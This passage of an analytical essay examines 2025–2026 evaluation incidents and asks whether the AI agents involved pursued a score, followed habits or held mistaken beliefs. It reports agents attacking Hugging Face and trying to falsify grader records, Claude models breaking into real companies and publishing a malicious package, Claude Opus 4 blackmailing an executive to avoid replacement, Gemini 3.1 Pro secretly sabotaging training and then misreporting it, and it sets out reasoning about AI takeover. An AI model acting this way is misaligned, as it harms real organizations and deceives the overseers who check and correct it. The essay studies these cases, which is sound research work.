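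The agents' scruples also look more like separate habits than a single goal. One agent proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent, 38148c, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent complied. But 38148c had itself found the login details that the attack started from, and it also discovered the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

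The score, the false belief and the habits probably worked together. The agents wanted to pass, so the check they imagined mattered to them, and their training in persistence and teamwork shaped how they responded. OpenAI's technical report calls their actions a byproduct of attempts to solve the evaluations, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls them misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions fit if the agents pursued a passing result rather than the skill it was supposed to measure.

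OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by truthfully telling half of the agents that only the flag counted. An agent that wanted to pass would then have submitted its calculated flag and stopped, while one acting from a habit of exploring and cooperating might have joined the attack anyway. METR couldn't run such an experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

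### Models that took real companies for part of an exercise

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during six runs.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine in a fictional setting. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

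In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target. The fictional company shared its name with a real website, so the model found the real company and attacked that instead. It took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's records. At first it assumed this was the intended target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

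Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of this concern by deciding that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognize the organizations that vouched for the security of its connections and the computers gave the year as 2026. The organizations and the date were both real. The model never reconsidered, and when automated scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

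The third model, an internal research model, failed to reach its intended target, then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. For most of the run, it assumed that everything it found was simulated. It later noticed that the machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

These accounts involve two separate beliefs, one about whether the target is real and one about whether attacking it is allowed. Mythos 5 wrongly believed its target was not real. In two of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the target was real but wrongly believed it was allowed to attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the target was real and that attacking it was not allowed, and attacked anyway, so Anthropic's incidents differ from OpenAI's in more than scale.

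Anthropic favours the explanation that the models were mistaken. It found no evidence that any of them pursued a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt gave the models false information, and security exercises normally contain realistic details, so a realistic target was weak evidence that something had gone wrong. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had been clear about which systems were in scope.

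This explanation is strongest for the research model, which stopped when its belief changed, and weakest for Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's analysis, models that recognized a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's account of the incident describes that assumption in only two of the four runs. In the other two, a desire to complete the exercise, or a habit of completing exercises, would explain the behaviour at least as well.

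Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it rejected a correct belief that would have required it to stop and adopted a false one that let it continue. A model pursuing the flag might well accept weak evidence for a conclusion that let it continue, but a model trained on many simulated networks and no real ones might accept the same evidence out of habit. The steps Mythos 5 took included setting up an email account and trying to get money for a phone number. Anthropic says that going to such lengths would probably have made a human participant realize that this was no longer an exercise.

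Anthropic observes that its newest model behaved best, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this because the three models faced different situations and nobody had planned a comparison. Anthropic was also reporting on its own products. At the time, it was discussing with METR an independent review that would include all the transcripts.

### Blackmail in tests that a model calls real

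In Anthropic's incidents, the models attacked real systems while they thought they were in an exercise. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, a model behaved worse when it said its situation was real.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that the executive is having an affair. The researchers made honest alternatives seem hopeless. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. The model could accept its replacement or blackmail the executive over the affair.

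Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs when it was threatened with replacement and had an instructed goal that conflicted with the company's plans. It did so in 86 when it faced only the threat of replacement. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. The high rates aren't estimates of how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make Claude models more likely to blackmail.

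To study how the model's belief about its situation affected its behavior, the researchers added a notice to the version with the threat of replacement. The notice told the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time, and didn't commit to either in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs it called an evaluation (about 21 of 324) and 55.1% of those it called real (about 59 of 107).

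All 500 runs were tests, so all 107 statements that the situation was real were false. Mistaken belief was associated with more harm here, as it was for Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 had mistaken a real situation for a test.

The two patterns are consistent because, in both, a model that believes it is in a test does what that kind of test seems to reward. The aim of a capture-the-flag exercise is to break in, so a model that thinks it is in one has grounds to attack. A model that notices it is in a test about blackmail can guess that the testers hope it will refuse. A goal about the score would produce this behaviour, but so would a habit of responding to exercises in the expected way, since training rewards the expected response. In the runs that Claude Opus 4 called real, other concerns may have mattered more. Anthropic couldn't tell how much the blackmail was due to a desire for self-preservation,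 to the bad argument that the model's survival served the company, or to suspicion of the setup.

The experiment also doesn't show that the belief caused the behaviour. The researchers didn't choose which runs the model would label real, so those runs may have differed in other ways. For instance, reasoning about how contrived the emails were might make the model both more likely to label the scenario a test and less likely to choose blackmail. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its output.

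Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test *evaluation awareness*. A more recent study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), recorded it in a different scenario and found no clear pattern. The study tested 12 models as research assistants at fictional AI laboratories. In the scenario, the team plans to train a model in a way that removes internal patterns connected with introspection. The assistant's message history shows that it objected and that the project leader overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the training would change nothing, then reported that everything had gone as planned. It admitted this only when the leader asked pointed questions.

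Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so in 1 of 20, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. One fewer case among the 12 would have made the two rates equal.

So suspecting a test didn't noticeably restrain this model. If it wanted to please its evaluators, it either misjudged what they wanted or cared more about stopping the experiment. Lynch and colleagues point out that the only model that repeatedly sabotaged in secret also suspected a test most often, and that both might come from recognizing the scenario. A model might, for example, take the situation for a story and play the rebellious assistant. Lynch and colleagues also had to search for scenarios that produced such failures, and Gemini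 3.1 Pro was one of the models they used in the search, so its high rate may partly reflect that choice. They add that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the 2025 figures don't describe its newer models.

### Would believing in a simulation restrain an AI?

Some AI researchers hope to use a model's uncertainty about whether its situation is real. They would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When the AI reached the real world, it might suspect that it was in another simulation and refrain from seizing power in case its real creators were watching.

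In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a very capable AI would realize it wasn't in a simulation. Reality is far larger and more detailed than any simulated environment, and holds far more computing power than the AI needs to run. It also contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist, through a species that evolved under simple physical laws and learned to build computers. And it responds in ways that would be very hard to fake. If the AI made a brilliant stock trade, a billion trades by intelligent humans might follow within a day, and a simulation's operators couldn't plausibly invent them all.

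The AI might still wonder whether our universe is a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would have no particular reason to think any simulators care how it treats people. The simulators might just as well object if it spared people. The AI would weigh these remote possibilities against the definite usefulness of the resources that humans control.

Let p be the AI's probability that it is in a simulation whose operators would punish it for seizing power. Let L be what it would lose in that case, and G what it would gain by seizing power if the world is real. The AI holds back if

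p × L > (1 − p) × G.

If L and G are equal, p must be above one half. If the AI becomes 99.9% sure that nobody will punish it, L must be more than 999 times as large as G. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect arguing that p will be tiny, and that a few imagined simulators with opposite preferences would cancel out much of what remains.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it particularly easy for an AI to spot when the real world is being passed off as a simulation, and the evidence from 2026 partly supports them. The prompt told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation, and in five of the six runs the model still worked out that its target was real. But Mythos 5 had access to the whole internet and decided that it was fake because of a date and some unfamiliar names. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about the far more capable AI they have in mind, but a current model can mistake the real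 world for a simulation.

The evidence on restraint counts against the proposal for a reason its supporters do not address. The proposal needs an AI that expects its watchers to punish harmful acts, but Mythos 5 thought it was in a simulation where success meant breaking in. That belief removed its one stated objection to publishing the package. Claude Opus 4 did blackmail less often in the runs it called an evaluation, which is the effect the proposal's supporters would hope for. But that protection would last only as long as the belief, and the blackmail rate was more than eight times as high in the runs it called real.

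The inequality also shows how making an AI believe it is in a simulation differs from giving it a virtual objective. For an AI that values only simulated outcomes, G is zero, so any p above zero is enough to hold it back. It would act in reality as it would in the simulation, like the AI that couldn't tell which bridge it was controlling. But the proposal's supporters want to restrain AIs that want something from the real world. If the simulation rewards break-ins, as a capture-the-flag exercise does, the same reasoning would lead an AI with a virtual objective to attempt them in reality too.

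### Why none of these models resembles the bridge AI

A capture-the-flag exercise consists of working computers with fictional names, and breaking into one takes the same commands as breaking into a company's server. This makes it different from a virtual model like the simulated river, where a submitted design can't affect real water. In Anthropic's tests, only a network setting and a sentence in the prompt separated the exercises from real systems. The setting was wrong, so the models' attacks reached real companies without any engineer deciding to deploy them.

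The score also depended on real computers. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, passing meant that a program on OpenAI's computers recorded a pass. They tried to find out how that program worked and to falsify the records they thought it would read. If they had a goal about the score, it was close to the physical reading or to a goal about a received signal. On the abstract reading, falsified records would have been useless to them, because they don't change whether an attack through the specified weakness succeeds.

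The Claude models also took into account whether a target was real. An AI with a purely virtual objective gains nothing by stopping when it learns that its target is real, but the research model did stop then, and Mythos 5 wrote that a real attack would be wrong. Anthropic had given all three models safety training, so they may have learned to care about real harm, or only to follow a rule against causing it. The blackmail scenario also gave its model considerations beyond the scenario's score, such as its own replacement and, in some versions, an instruction to serve American interests.

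A cleaner test would keep the scoring fixed and vary only what the model is told about the real world. Researchers could run the same exercise many times against harmless replicas, telling the model in half of the runs that the target belongs to a real hospital. A model with a purely virtual objective would attack equally often in both halves. So would a model that aimed only for a high score, but it would also tamper with the scorer when it had the chance. A model that cared about real patients would attack less often when told about the hospital. The results would be hard to interpret, however, if the model suspected a test, because it might assume the hospital was fictional, as Mythos 5 did with the security company's scanner.
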